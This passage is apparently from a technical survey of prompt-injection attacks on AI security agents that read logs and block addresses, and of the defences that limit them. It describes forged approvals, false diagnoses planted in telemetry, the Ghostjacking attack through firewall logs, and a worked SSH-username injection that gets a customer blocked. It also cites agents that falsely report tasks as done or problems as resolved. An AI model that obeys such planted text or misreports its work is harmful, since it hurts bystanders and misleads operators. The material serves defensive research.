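Half of the attacks were crude orders to ignore policy, which succeeded 67.5 percent of the time. The other half used forged approvals, false emergencies or fake updates to the company's procedures, and succeeded 97.5 percent of the time. Forged approvals are particularly relevant to an agent that needs permission before it blocks. If the agent learns of an approval from a ticket or chat message, anyone who can write in that ticket or chat can forge one.

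### False diagnoses

Pasquini and colleagues planted a believable but false explanation of a fault, along with a harmful fix. This worked better than giving the agent an order or pretending to have authority. The agent was looking for an explanation and a fix, so it could accept both without abandoning its task.

The researchers tested agents for IT operations, which read telemetry to find out why a service is failing and then repair it. The attacker had no password and no knowledge of the system's internals. The researchers' software sent requests that were bound to fail and that contained the false diagnosis. The resulting errors put that text into the telemetry and set off the alert that started the agent.

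The researchers tested every combination of two kinds of agent, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), three test applications and three harmful fixes, such as returning to a software version with known security flaws. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials in all. The agent proposed or carried out the attacker's fix in 90 percent of the trials. A third model judged the results, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 of its judgements by hand.

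For comparison, ten standard injections from public sources all failed against the application, model and agent that had been easiest to fool. In 53.6 percent of these runs, the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. A security team that tested its agent only with well-known injections would have concluded that it was safe.

The attack's success also depended on the format of the telemetry. It succeeded least often, in 82 percent of trials, against a hotel-booking application that recorded only the web addresses of requests. The encoding used in web addresses garbled the planted text, and the agents often ignored it. The attack worked less often against GPT-4.1 than against the older GPT-4o, but it still succeeded 82.2 percent of the time when the more elaborate of the two agents used GPT-4.1.

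The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent added the exact version of the server software, which the planted text did not mention. An engineer reviewing the report would have seen accurate internal information next to the attacker's proposal.

Pasquini and colleagues expect the method to work against security operations centres too, but leave testing this to future work. A security agent may be less likely to accept planted text than an agent looking for a software fault, because its task involves hostile text. But its task also includes explaining attacks, and a planted explanation could blame an innocent address. OpenSec's fake security advisories and forged log entries succeeded, which suggests that security agents face at least some of the same danger.

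### An attack delivered by a blocked request

An agent can still read the text of a blocked request if the firewall logs it. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack they call Ghostjacking. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and copied it word for word into a log. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the copied text. It changed the DNS settings so that the company's domain led to the attacker, and reported the problem as resolved.

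Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* points out that this could quietly reroute a company's email as well as its web traffic. Tenet says the attack worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 60 to 98 percent. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so it has an interest in dramatic results.

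The firewall worked as intended, and the weakness was in the later review. SC Media reports that the planted text takes effect when a user asks the agent to review and fix errors. A simple network firewall that discards packets by address usually records little of their content, but a web application firewall's log may preserve the attacker's text. VibeWAF's model is even more exposed because it reads unfamiliar requests directly. A malicious request that tricked the model into classifying it as harmless could produce a rule allowing similar attacks.

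Tenet demonstrated a related problem in Sentry, a service that tracks software errors. Sentry's own AI agent accepted a false fix from a planted error report and passed it to a coding agent. The fix now appeared to come from Sentry's agent rather than an outsider, and the coding agent followed it and ran the attacker's code. In a SOC where one model sorts alerts and another blocks addresses, the first could pass a false diagnosis to the second in the same way.

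### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model that log text is evidence, not instructions. Pandey and Bhujang tested three versions of this idea. The first put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The third used the tags and warning but made the model choose from a few fixed answers. Averaged over all tasks and attacks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6 percent with no defence to 17.3, 13.2 and 11.8 percent respectively.

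These averages include the two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, so they understate the threat from an attacker who knows which kinds work and uses only those. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average falls from about 51 percent to 24 percent.

The defence with the best average wasn't the best for every task. Tags and a warning cut the success rate of forged-authority attacks on the labelling task from 68 to 15 percent, but the rate rose to 33 percent when the model had to choose from fixed answers. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the forced choice made the model more likely to label doubtful cases "harmless".

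Shayoni and colleagues obtained a larger improvement. A warning in the prompt reduced the rate of unsafe actions from 82.5 to 25.6 percent. The rate was 21.7 percent with the warning repeated after the untrusted text, and 18.3 percent with markers showing where that text began and ended. The lowest rate for a model-based defence was 10 percent, achieved when the same model checked the proposed action without seeing the untrusted text.

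The models behind this average differed widely. With the untrusted text marked, Llama 3.1 8B chose an unsafe action in 1.25 percent of trials, Mistral 7B in 5 percent and Qwen2.5 7B in 48.75 percent. The larger Llama 3.3 70B was the easiest model to manipulate in LogJack, so a model's maker and size don't reliably predict how well it resists manipulation. A team that changes its agent's model needs to test the same warning again.

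### Filters that look for attacks

A filter can inspect text before the agent reads it. Shah tested several commercial and open-source filters on the LogJack attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected 1 of the 32 attacks, and Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI detected 1 but also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect the results of tool calls, so it never examined the logs. The filters detected the planted text when Shah submitted it without the surrounding log format, which suggests that timestamps and error codes made it look routine.

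Filters also caught few of the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues used in their attacks. Microsoft's filter and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them, and DataSentinel, a model trained to find injections, caught 15 percent.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, report far better results on a system derived from Wazuh. They put a separate check in front of the model that analyses alerts. The check uses a language model to classify whether a message only describes an attack or contains instructions from an attacker. It raised detection from 25 to 94.5 percent of 200 hostile inputs and wrongly stopped only 1 of 1,000 harmless log lines.

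The hostile inputs probably explain much of the difference. Koutidis and colleagues took them from three public collections used to test whether models will help with harmful requests, and put them into log entries. Such a request looks more out of place in a server log than a plausible diagnosis does, so their result is weak evidence of how well the check would detect false diagnoses.

The check also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. At that speed, a machine handling one message at a time could process about 6,000 a day. That may be enough for alerts but not for raw logs, which can run to millions of lines. A smaller model that screened messages first cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58 percent.

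In a live test, the same system proposed 36 blocks in response to simulated password guessing, all aimed at the correct address. It carried out none of them because Koutidis and colleagues had set it to require approval. One of the alerts contained planted text, and the model still chose the right target, but one such alert is too few to show that the model resists this kind of attack.

*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 poisoned alerts on a Wazuh-based agent that can block an address, delete a file, stop a process or do nothing. A filter that looks for known phrases caught 3. A second check, in which Google's Gemma 3 12B examined the text for hidden instructions, caught 18. Of the two that got through, one tried to misuse the agent's tools and the other overrode its instructions.

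The test used only 20 alerts, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. None of the alerts were harmless, so the test doesn't show how often the check would interfere with normal work. Gemma both checked and analysed the alerts, so wording that works against it in one role may also work in the other.

If a filter simply discards log entries that contain injections, an attacker could hide a real attack from the agent by adding an obvious injection to it. Gazani and colleagues avoid this by sending each detected injection back to Wazuh as a high-severity alert for an analyst. An injection is good evidence of an attack, because ordinary users have little reason to put instructions for an AI in a username.

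### The cost of combining defences

Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, stronger prompts and output checks. This reduced successful attacks by 90.4 percent, but 8.4 percent of attacks still worked. If an attacker sends 20 different attempts, each with an independent 8.4 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.916²⁰, or about 83 percent.

Adding more defences can also leave an agent unable to do most of its work. In *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 66 arrangements of 13 defences, including the option of no defence. Their main tests used office tasks such as banking and messaging, not security logs. One arrangement of four defences stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 5 percent of harmless tasks. Without defences, the agent finished 80 percent, and 13.3 percent of attacks succeeded.

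Many of the failures came from defences interfering with one another. One defence might rewrite or remove text that a later one needed to confirm that an action was legitimate. On a security network, if a filter deleted the line containing 203.0.113.45, a later check could find no evidence for blocking that address and reject the correct block.

A pair of lighter defences did much better, letting through 0.4 percent of attacks while the agent finished 77.5 percent of harmless tasks. But when Chen and colleagues designed attacks around the defences in use, the pair and the set of four each let through 8 percent. The extra defences took away most of the agent's usefulness without protecting it better against an attacker who knew which defences it had.

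### Removing the attacker's text

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues designed, removes all text that outsiders can write, whether or not it looks suspicious.

Before deploying the agent, the defender sends the application many requests with a unique marker in every field that a user can fill in. The software then searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. An outsider can write to any place where it appears. A language model produces a template for each kind of entry, showing which part comes from the user.

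When the agent later asks for telemetry, AIOpsShield matches each entry against the templates and replaces the user's text with a label. For the password case, the result would look roughly like this:

```
before:  Failed password for invalid user [attacker's text]
         from 203.0.113.45
after:   Failed password for invalid user Username#12
         from 203.0.113.45
```

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell whether the attacker tried one username 400 times or 400 usernames once each. The original log doesn't change, and human analysts can still read it.

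AIOpsShield needed 84, 12 and 132 templates for the three test applications. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. They also gave an agent 12 ordinary fault-finding tasks, three times each, to see whether the missing text affected its performance. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. However, half of the tasks were too hard or nearly too hard for the agent, which left fewer chances to detect any harm from the defence.

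The protection depends on how thoroughly the defender searched for user-written fields. If the search misses a page, or a software update adds a new kind of error message, the agent will receive the attacker's text unchanged. Free-form entries may not fit any template. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that people check the model-written templates. The defence doesn't cover text from other sources, such as a malicious tool. The researchers repeated their original attacks and did not design new ones to get around the templates.

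AIOpsShield assumes that user-written text contributes little to finding the cause of a fault, but the researchers tested this only on problems such as a wrongly configured port. In a security investigation, the attacker's text may be the main evidence. If the defence hides the contents of a web request, an attempt to insert database commands may look like an ordinary error. In the password case, it would hide whether the attacker was trying common names such as "admin" or the names of real employees, which could point to a leaked staff list.

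An ordinary IDS could read the original text and pass only its verdict to the agent, such as "database attack from 203.0.113.45". The agent would then have the IDS's findings, but it couldn't detect anything in the text that the IDS had missed. Detecting what an IDS misses is one of the main reasons to use a language model, so AIOpsShield probably suits an agent that carries out routine blocks better than one that investigates unfamiliar attacks.

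### Why the success rates differ so much

The success rates in these studies measure different things. Pandey and Bhujang, Karanjai and colleagues, and the Emerging Evaluations Project examined what models wrote for analysts. Pasquini and colleagues counted a harmful fix as a success whether the agent proposed it or carried it out. Shah counted commands that agents tried to run, and Shayoni and colleagues counted a single choice of a simulated tool. None of these studies gave a model a working tool for blocking IP addresses and measured how often planted text made it block the wrong one.

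Most of the models are also out of date. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and the three models in NetInjectBench are small even by 2024 standards. The newest models Shah tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, come from early 2026, and stronger ones have replaced them. Chen and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, but to repair combinations of defences, not as a target of attacks.

Newer models seem to resist planted text better, but the ranking depends on the test. In LogJack, the two Claude models ran far fewer planted commands than most others, and GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4o against false diagnoses. Opus 4.6 ran the planted command in only 8.8 percent of LogJack trials, yet OpenSec's fake advisories and forged entries influenced it more than any other model tested. OpenSec defines a successful attack more loosely, which may explain part of the difference.

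Ghostjacking, the most recent demonstration, had a high success rate against Claude Code, so newer agents may still be vulnerable. The result doesn't show how well any particular model resists the attack, because Claude Code can run on different models.

In a separate laboratory test, Tenet used one AI agent to develop an attack on another. The attacking agent used each refusal to work out what wording the target might accept, and it eventually succeeded. Most of the other studies used attacks that didn't adapt to the model's answers. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6's result in LogJack, where it ran no planted commands in 160 trials, is statistically consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 100 requests to a public web server takes almost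 no effort.

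## Which checks can be enforced outside the model?

An attacker may get a model to request a harmful block by wording a log entry cleverly, but the separate software that carries out the request can check it first. Unlike a warning in the prompt, a check in ordinary code doesn't get weaker as the attacker's wording gets more persuasive.

### The model proposes and ordinary code decides

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) calls this arrangement a Command Gate. The gate has a finite list of actions, a type for each parameter, a set of policy conditions, and a function that returns "allow" or "deny". The model picks an action from the list and fills in the parameters. A program with no language model then evaluates the function, taking into account who is asking and what the session may do.

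The paper gives a theorem that no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from the list or that the function denies. The theorem requires that the function be deterministic and contain no language model, and that every action pass through it. The last condition is easy to break. An agent whose blocking tool is behind a gate can still change the firewall directly if it also has a general command-line tool.

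The theorem also covers only the actions that the function denies. If the function allows a block on a customer's address, the gate will let it through every time.

*CyberLLM* (2026), a design for defending vehicles, checks each proposed action with fixed code and with a second language model, which judges whether the action serves its stated objective. The action runs only if it passes both checks, so an attacker who fools the second model still cannot run an action that the fixed code rejects.

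### Separate permissions for reading and acting

Agents often have more permissions than they need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task requires them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege into five levels, which would apply to the password case as follows:

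- **Tools:** an agent that only investigates gets the log search and no blocking tool.
- **Steps:** the blocking tool becomes available only after a log search.
- **Arguments:** the agent may block one address on one machine, not a whole range everywhere.
- **Data:** the log search returns recent failed logins and leaves out everything else.
- **Delegation:** a second agent that summarises logs doesn't inherit the permission to block.

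Like gensecaihq's program, Wazuh can separate reading from acting. Its *RBAC Reference* lists running active-response commands as a separate permission. A planted log entry can't make a read-only LLM agent block anyone, but an agent that blocks addresses must have this permission.

### Right tool, wrong arguments

A fixed list of allowed actions stops an agent from taking unplanned actions, such as deleting files when its job is to block addresses. But the agent uses the same tool to block an attacker as to block a payment provider, so a list of tool names can't allow one and prevent the other.

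In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often existing defences permit wrong tool calls. They took 97 harmless office tasks from a public benchmark, generated calls that each task needed and calls that it didn't, and tested whether five defences would permit each one. In one task, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. The table shows how the defences handled the correct payment and three wrong ones.

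| Defence | 1,200 (correct) | "12000.0" as text | 0 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Permission Assistant | allowed | refused | refused | refused |
| CaMeL | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| AC4A, using Claude Sonnet 5 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| AC4A, using Claude Haiku 4.5 | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | allowed | no result | refused | refused |

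AC4A enforces its policy with ordinary code, but a language model writes the policy, and switching to a different model reversed every answer. A blocking agent has so few tools that a person can write its policy instead.

Sharma and colleagues summarise the excess permissions in a score:

```
            total weight of unneeded calls the defence allows
leakage  =  -------------------------------------------------
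                 total weight of all unneeded calls
```

The weights reflect possible harm. A reversible call has a weight of 1 if it affects only the user and 3 if it affects someone else. For irreversible calls, the weights are 9 and 27. Suppose the unneeded calls are an extra log search (1), a one-hour block on a customer (3), and the deletion of a file that customers rely on (27). A gate that allows the search and the block has a leakage of 4/31, or 13 percent, while one that allows only the deletion has a leakage of 27/31, or 87 percent. The weights are crude for blocking, because a one-hour block on a payment provider would also count as 3.

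A gate that refuses everything has no leakage, so Sharma and colleagues also measured the share of needed calls that each defence allowed. Stricter defences didn't always make the agent less useful. Two of the defences had almost the same leakage, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly stricter one.

A gate can check the type and limits of each argument to a blocking tool. It can require a single address instead of a range, a machine from the company's inventory, and a duration of at most an hour. It should also reject a call that leaves out the machine. Tracecat's *Wazuh*, a reference page for software that automates security work, warns that Wazuh runs a command on every machine if the call names none. These limits would stop many of the faulty rules that a model can produce from an ambiguous request, but they can't catch swapped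 digits in an address.

### Does the evidence support the target?

A grounding check tests whether the target of a proposed action appears in the evidence the agent received. If the model swaps two digits or invents an address, that address probably won't be in the evidence, and the check can reject the call. The check has to convert addresses to a standard form before comparing them, because the same IPv6 address can be written in several ways.

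An address's presence in a log is weak evidence that it is malicious, though. A web server logs the address of every visitor, so the check would allow a block on any of them.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the evidence must support the particular action on the particular target. In its example, an agent wants to refund charge C2 as a duplicate but has looked up only charge C1. The agent has no evidence for the refund, even if C2 is a duplicate and the refund succeeds. Likewise, a log entry showing that an address visited the home page doesn't support blocking that address for password guessing.

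Software can also keep track of where each value came from. In the scheme described in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), every value has a tag with its sources O, its trust level τ and any outstanding checks B. When the software combines two values, it merges their tags:

```
merge( (O1, τ1, B1), (O2, τ2, B2) )
      =  ( O1 ∪ O2,  min(τ1, τ2),  B1 ∪ B2 )
```

Data combined from two inputs keeps all their sources and outstanding checks, and takes the lower of their two trust levels. Text from an attacker therefore can't become trusted by passing through a summary or another tool.

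The software has to separate the source address from the username in each SSH log line before the model sees them, because the server writes the address but the attacker chooses the username. If the software tagged the whole line as untrusted, the gate would reject even the correct address, and if it tagged the line as trusted, the gate would accept an address planted in the username.

Checking which machine sent a log doesn't keep attacker-written text out of it. *CyberLLM* requires every input behind an action to come from an authenticated source, but a genuine web server meets that requirement when it forwards an accurate record of what the attacker typed.

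### PocketAgents: 18 attacks on a test network

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, in *PocketAgents*, put several of these checks around language models and tested them against simulated attacks. They published the work at SBSeg 2026, a Brazilian cybersecurity symposium. Each agent in their system consists of three data files:

- **The manifest** lists the type of alert that starts the agent, the actions it may request, the fields its report must contain, and limits on its searches.
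- **The prompt** explains how to investigate.
- **The context file** describes the network, including trusted address ranges, the role of each machine and the traffic to expect.

Someone can add an agent without writing new code, provided the agent uses an action the system already supports. A reviewer can then read its manifest to see everything the agent may request.

When an alert arrives, the shared software picks the matching agent and gives its model read-only access to one telemetry store. The manifest limits how many searches the model can run and how many records each one returns. In one trial, the model stayed within these limits by grouping connections by program, destination and port instead of reading them one by one.

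The model must finish with a typed report, which includes a yes-or-no field for whether the attack is confirmed. The software rejects a report that it can't parse, that lacks a required field, or that requests an action not in the manifest. Barbieri and colleagues also define a grounding check, but the software doesn't enforce it. They applied it to the records after the trials.

The simulated attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware used against the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021. One agent looked for command-and-control traffic between compromised machines and the attacker's server, and the other looked for exfiltration, the transfer of stolen data out of the network. Both could request only a network block. Each agent ran three times with each of three models.

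| Agent and model | Valid block | Malformed report | Decided not to act | Average seconds to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 0 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Command and control, GPT-4o mini | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50.0 |
| Command and control, GPT-5.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 32.0 |
| Exfiltration, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 1 | 0 | 75.0 |
| Exfiltration, GPT-4o mini | 0 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Exfiltration, GPT-5.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 34.7 |

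Thirteen of the 18 trials ended in a valid block, 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt. In all 13, the attacker got no further than the first machine and stole no files. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

In four of the failures, the final answer lacked the required report. GPT-4o mini wrote a prose analysis instead three times. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports during one investigation but didn't include one in its final answer. The software ignored the earlier reports because the model's conclusion might have changed. In the remaining failure, GPT-4o mini returned a valid report that didn't confirm the attack.

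The gate worked as designed in all five cases, but the attack still succeeded each time. Rejecting a malformed report protects bystanders from an unclear command but does not stop the attacker. A deployed system should pass rejected reports to a person or a simpler automatic rule.

In one trial, the correct block depended on the port as well as the address. A security tool flagged a web server as suspicious, and GPT-5.2 found that the server had two kinds of connection to 192.168.1.225. Those on port 9200 carried monitoring data. On port 8888, a program with the same name as a legitimate monitoring program, splunkd, was repeatedly contacting the attacker's control server. The model reported the address together with port 8888, and the software blocked only that combination.

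Blocking the whole address would have passed a grounding check, but it would have cut off the monitoring data as well as the attack. Wazuh's firewall-drop would have had this effect because it blocks every port. Barbieri and colleagues point out that a fixed rule based on the address alone would either stop the monitoring or miss the attack. A fixed rule could also include the port, but only if someone knew the port in advance.

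Every trial contained an attack, so the trials can't show how often the agents would block harmless traffic. All 13 blocks hit the right target, but the trials repeated one scenario. Even if they had been independent, the result would be consistent with a wrong-target rate of up to about 20 percent. Barbieri and colleagues also didn't test the agents on logs containing planted text. They point out that a misled model could request only the actions in its manifest, but the only action in these trials was a block, which is enough to harm a bystander.

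The trials also didn't include runs of the same models without the gate, so they don't show whether the gate improved the results. Each agent had only one prompt, which may have suited some models better than others. Two of the three models date from 2024, and GPT-5.2, the newest, stopped the attack in all six of its trials.

The researchers planned 36 trials with six models, but the providers rejected every request to three of the models. Two of the model names no longer worked, and the third model didn't accept one of the settings. On a live network, an agent that depended on one of those models would have stopped responding to attacks.

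### Limits on a permitted block

A never-block list contains addresses that the gate will not block, whatever the evidence. Wazuh lets administrators list single addresses, ranges and hostnames. The list can prevent an agent from locking out the people who would have to repair its mistakes. But it can't include every customer, and it protects an attacker who takes over a listed machine.

The design in *SENTINEL-RL* tests each containment action on a simulated copy of the network before carrying it out. The simulation could reveal that a machine is the only working DNS server even if nobody had put it on a list. It would be less useful for testing a block on a customer, because customers' machines aren't part of the company's network.

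A rate limit restricts how quickly an agent's mistakes can accumulate. PolicyLayer recommends at most ten calls a minute for the OPNsense blocking tool, which still allows 14,400 a day. A single call could also block thousands of addresses if the tool accepts ranges. A cap on the number of addresses blocked at the same time would limit the harm more directly, but an attacker with many addresses could reach the cap with some of them and continue from the rest.

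An operator can also test a policy before it affects anyone. PidginHost documents a security tool for web-hosting servers. By default, the tool records the addresses it would have blocked but does not change the firewall. A few weeks of these records from ordinary traffic would provide the evidence about wrong blocks that the PocketAgents trials lack.

### Ending and undoing a block

An expiry time limits the harm from a wrong block that nobody notices. According to a NIST security standard quoted by Wazuh, automatic login lockouts are usually temporary because they could otherwise deny service to legitimate users.

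A block expires only when software removes the rule, which can happen too early or not at all. In a mailing list reply to Tridici (2021), *Fastest way to remove an IP address blocked permanently by firewalld service*, Julia Magán Rodríguez wrote that restarting Wazuh's host program cancels timed blocks early, which would let an attacker back in. On Windows, restarting the machine during one type of block can make that block permanent. A gate should therefore check the firewall after the expiry time to confirm that the rule is gone.

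An attacker can also get around a one-hour limit on blocks by planting the same address in the log every hour, if the agent renews the block each time. A gate can count renewals and send repeated ones to a person.

*SENTINEL-RL* requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes, so that a mistake can be undone once somebody notices it. The script goes into the incident ticket for the analyst, who can run it with one click. Preparing the script in advance helps because working out how to reverse an action can take a long time. Tridici had set up permanent blocks and occasionally needed to remove one from an address that wasn't an attacker's. Deleting the rule on the affected machine worked, but Magán Rodríguez took a week to find a way to do it from the central manager, using a custom program.

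Rollback is rare in research on agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Few of those could undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public reports of people using recovery features in real work, mostly with coding agents. Of 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 had an unclear outcome. Rollback fully succeeded in 1 of 15 reports. Most of the reports came from bug trackers, where people rarely report that something worked, so these figures aren't failure rates. None of the 38 practical systems in the study could reverse an effect the agent had already had on an outside system.

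A firewall rule is easier to reverse than a sent payment, since deleting the rule restores access. But undoing a change can remove too much. Hapuarachchi describes someone who undid a coding agent's bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. The blocking script in *Wazuh Active Response Silent Failure on RHEL/firewalld* (Chris W, 2026) could cause a similar loss. On its first run after a restart, it deletes existing rules that reject traffic and doesn't check who added them, so it could remove a block that an administrator had set up by hand.

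### Recording what the firewall did

An audit record helps people find and repair a wrong block, but doesn't prevent one. In Hapuarachchi's data, logs of the agent's actions had the best results of any recovery feature, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures. For a blocking agent, the record should include the user's request, the evidence the model received, the call it proposed, the result of each check, and the state of the firewall afterwards.

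Checks have to read the firewall's state from the firewall itself, because the model's account of it may be wrong. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, describes several cases in which agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

A message that the software sent a block command doesn't show that the block took effect. Chris W's post describes a server on which Wazuh sent the command but no firewall rule appeared. The active response log stayed empty or showed only a format error. Claude wrote the post and Chris W didn't proofread it carefully, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens. Wazuh's *How to configure active response* gives the log's location on each machine. A gate can read the log and then check that the new rule is in the firewall.

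### Wazuh Mobius

Wazuh sells a service called Mobius that combines many of these checks. Wazuh's *What is Mobius?* describes a language model that reads every alert from a customer's Wazuh system and gives it a verdict, a risk score and a written explanation. Mobius groups the serious alerts into incidents and reviews them again. It can then block the attacker's IP address, the only action it supports so far.

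Mobius runs in the cloud and reaches the customer's system through a small program called a connector. According to Wazuh's *How the connector works*, the connector accepts a fixed list of read operations and has one separate path for blocking. The owner of a machine can turn blocking off in the connector, and Mobius then can't turn it back on.

Blocking is off by default in Wazuh's Mobius, and customers who enable it can choose between two modes. In the default mode, an analyst sees each proposed block with the reasons and evidence, then approves or rejects it. In automatic mode, Mobius blocks immediately for alert types the customer has chosen. In both modes, it blocks an address only on the affected machine and never blocks addresses on the customer's never-block list. Wazuh recommends adding vulnerability scanners, the machines that administrators log in through, and the administrators'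 own network to this list before turning on automatic mode.

Some cases wait for approval even in automatic mode:

- The alert came from the machine that runs the Wazuh manager.
- Mobius reached its verdict from a pattern across many alerts, not from the evidence in the alert itself.
- The address is inside the customer's network, and the customer has turned off automatic blocks on internal addresses.

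Wazuh enables automatic blocks on internal addresses by default because a compromised machine can spread an attack to its neighbours. But internal addresses also include the monitoring and identity servers, where a block can do the most damage, so safety depends heavily on how complete the never-block list is.

Mobius takes at most one action per attacking address per hour, so a burst of alerts about the same address produces one block instead of dozens. The total number of actions has no limit, so if 500 addresses appear as attackers, Mobius could propose or carry out 500 blocks in an hour.

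The hourly limit covers the customer's whole environment, but each block protects only one machine. As Wazuh describes the rules, an attacker blocked on one server could use the same address against another for the rest of the hour. Failed blocks also count toward the limit, so one could use up that hour's action.

Mobius marks a block as "Launched" as soon as it sends the command, without waiting for confirmation that the block took effect. It shows a failure if the Wazuh manager rejects the command. But if the manager accepts the command and the script on the machine does nothing, as in Chris W's case, the history would still show "Launched" while the attack continued. An operator who relies on automatic mode needs a separate check of the firewall.

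### Two addresses, one set of checks

Suppose that, in the password case, a company puts a gate between its agent and the web server's firewall. The gate allows only one type of action, blocking a single address on one named machine for at most an hour. The address must appear in the results of the agent's log search and must not be on the never-block list. The gate allows at most ten blocks an hour, and it confirms and records every change.

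The model correctly requests a one-hour block of 203.0.113.45 on port 22 of web-01. The request passes every check, and the password guessing stops.

Now suppose that the attacker puts a false source address in the username:

```
Failed password for invalid user oracle from 198.51.100.20 port 22 ssh2
    from 203.0.113.45 port 50124 ssh2
```

The username is everything from "oracle" to the first "ssh2". The address 198.51.100.20 belongs to the office of a customer that uploads orders to the server over SSH. As in LevelBlue's demonstrations, the model mistakes the planted address for the source and requests a block on it.

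| Check | Attacker, 203.0.113.45 | Customer, 198.51.100.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and action | allowed | allowed |
| Argument types | one address, one machine, one hour | one address, one machine, one hour |
| Grounding | appears in the log | appears in the log, but only in usernames |
| Never-block list | not listed | not listed, because it isn't company equipment |
| Rate limit | first block this hour | first block this hour |
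| Expiry and reversal | ready | ready |
| Audit record | correct block, with evidence | wrong block, with evidence that seems to support it |

The request to block the customer also passes every check. The customer's orders stop arriving, while the attacker keeps guessing passwords from an unblocked address. The gate does limit the harm, because the customer loses access to one port on one machine for an hour and can still use the website.

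The company can fix this weakness by having ordinary code extract the source address and count the failed logins from that address. The code has to read the line from the end, because the first "from" is part of the attacker's text. The code would then find no failed logins from 198.51.100.20, and the gate would reject the block.

But suppose the attacker takes over a laptop in the customer's office and guesses passwords from there. 198.51.100.20 really is the source of hundreds of failed logins. The address is in the field that the server writes and the count is accurate, so the request passes every check, including the new one. The block stops the attacker, but it also stops orders from everyone else in the office. The log doesn't show how many people share the address, so the gate can't compare their losses with the harm from the attack unless the company supplies that number from another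 source.

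## When should a person have to approve the action?

Code alone couldn't detect that blocking 198.51.100.20 would stop a whole office from sending orders. An analyst who knew the customer might have seen the problem and locked the account under attack instead. But the attacker keeps guessing passwords in the time it takes the analyst to notice and consider the request.

### Can people respond fast enough?

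In *When Guardrails Break*, Carignan (2026) presents the security company Darktrace's argument that an AI system can leak data and change records before an analyst has time to step in, if it misunderstands its task or an attacker controls it. Darktrace sells software that contains attacks automatically, so it benefits if customers believe that people are too slow.

Carignan also accepts that a badly chosen response can isolate the wrong machine or block a legitimate user, and may do more damage than the original incident. Carignan calls it reasonable that security teams are reluctant to let LLM agents contain attacks, and argues that a language model shouldn't make such decisions alone. Darktrace instead combines several kinds of model and interrupts only the suspicious activity, which gives people time to investigate.

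CrowdStrike (2026), which also sells security software, measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. In criminal attacks in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. Some criminal groups break in and then hand their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

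The 22 seconds measures how quickly the first group hands off to the second, not how long defenders have to stop an attack. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so the hand-off can be almost immediate even if the serious damage comes much later. Kutscher also reports that the median intruder went undetected for 14 days. Waiting ten minutes for approval adds very little to two weeks, and in such cases better detection would help more than faster blocking.

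Approval time matters more when an alert arrives early in an attack. When every alert in Canale's simulated company went to a person, containment typically took about as long as the average intruder needs to reach a second machine, according to CrowdStrike's figures. Acting on the model's verdicts instead was about three times as fast, but the system then contained only about half as many attacks. Removing the person wouldn't be enough against the fastest intruders, since the agents in PocketAgents took 26 to 76 seconds to block. A fixed rule that doesn't call a language model would have a better chance.

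### The Five Eyes guidance

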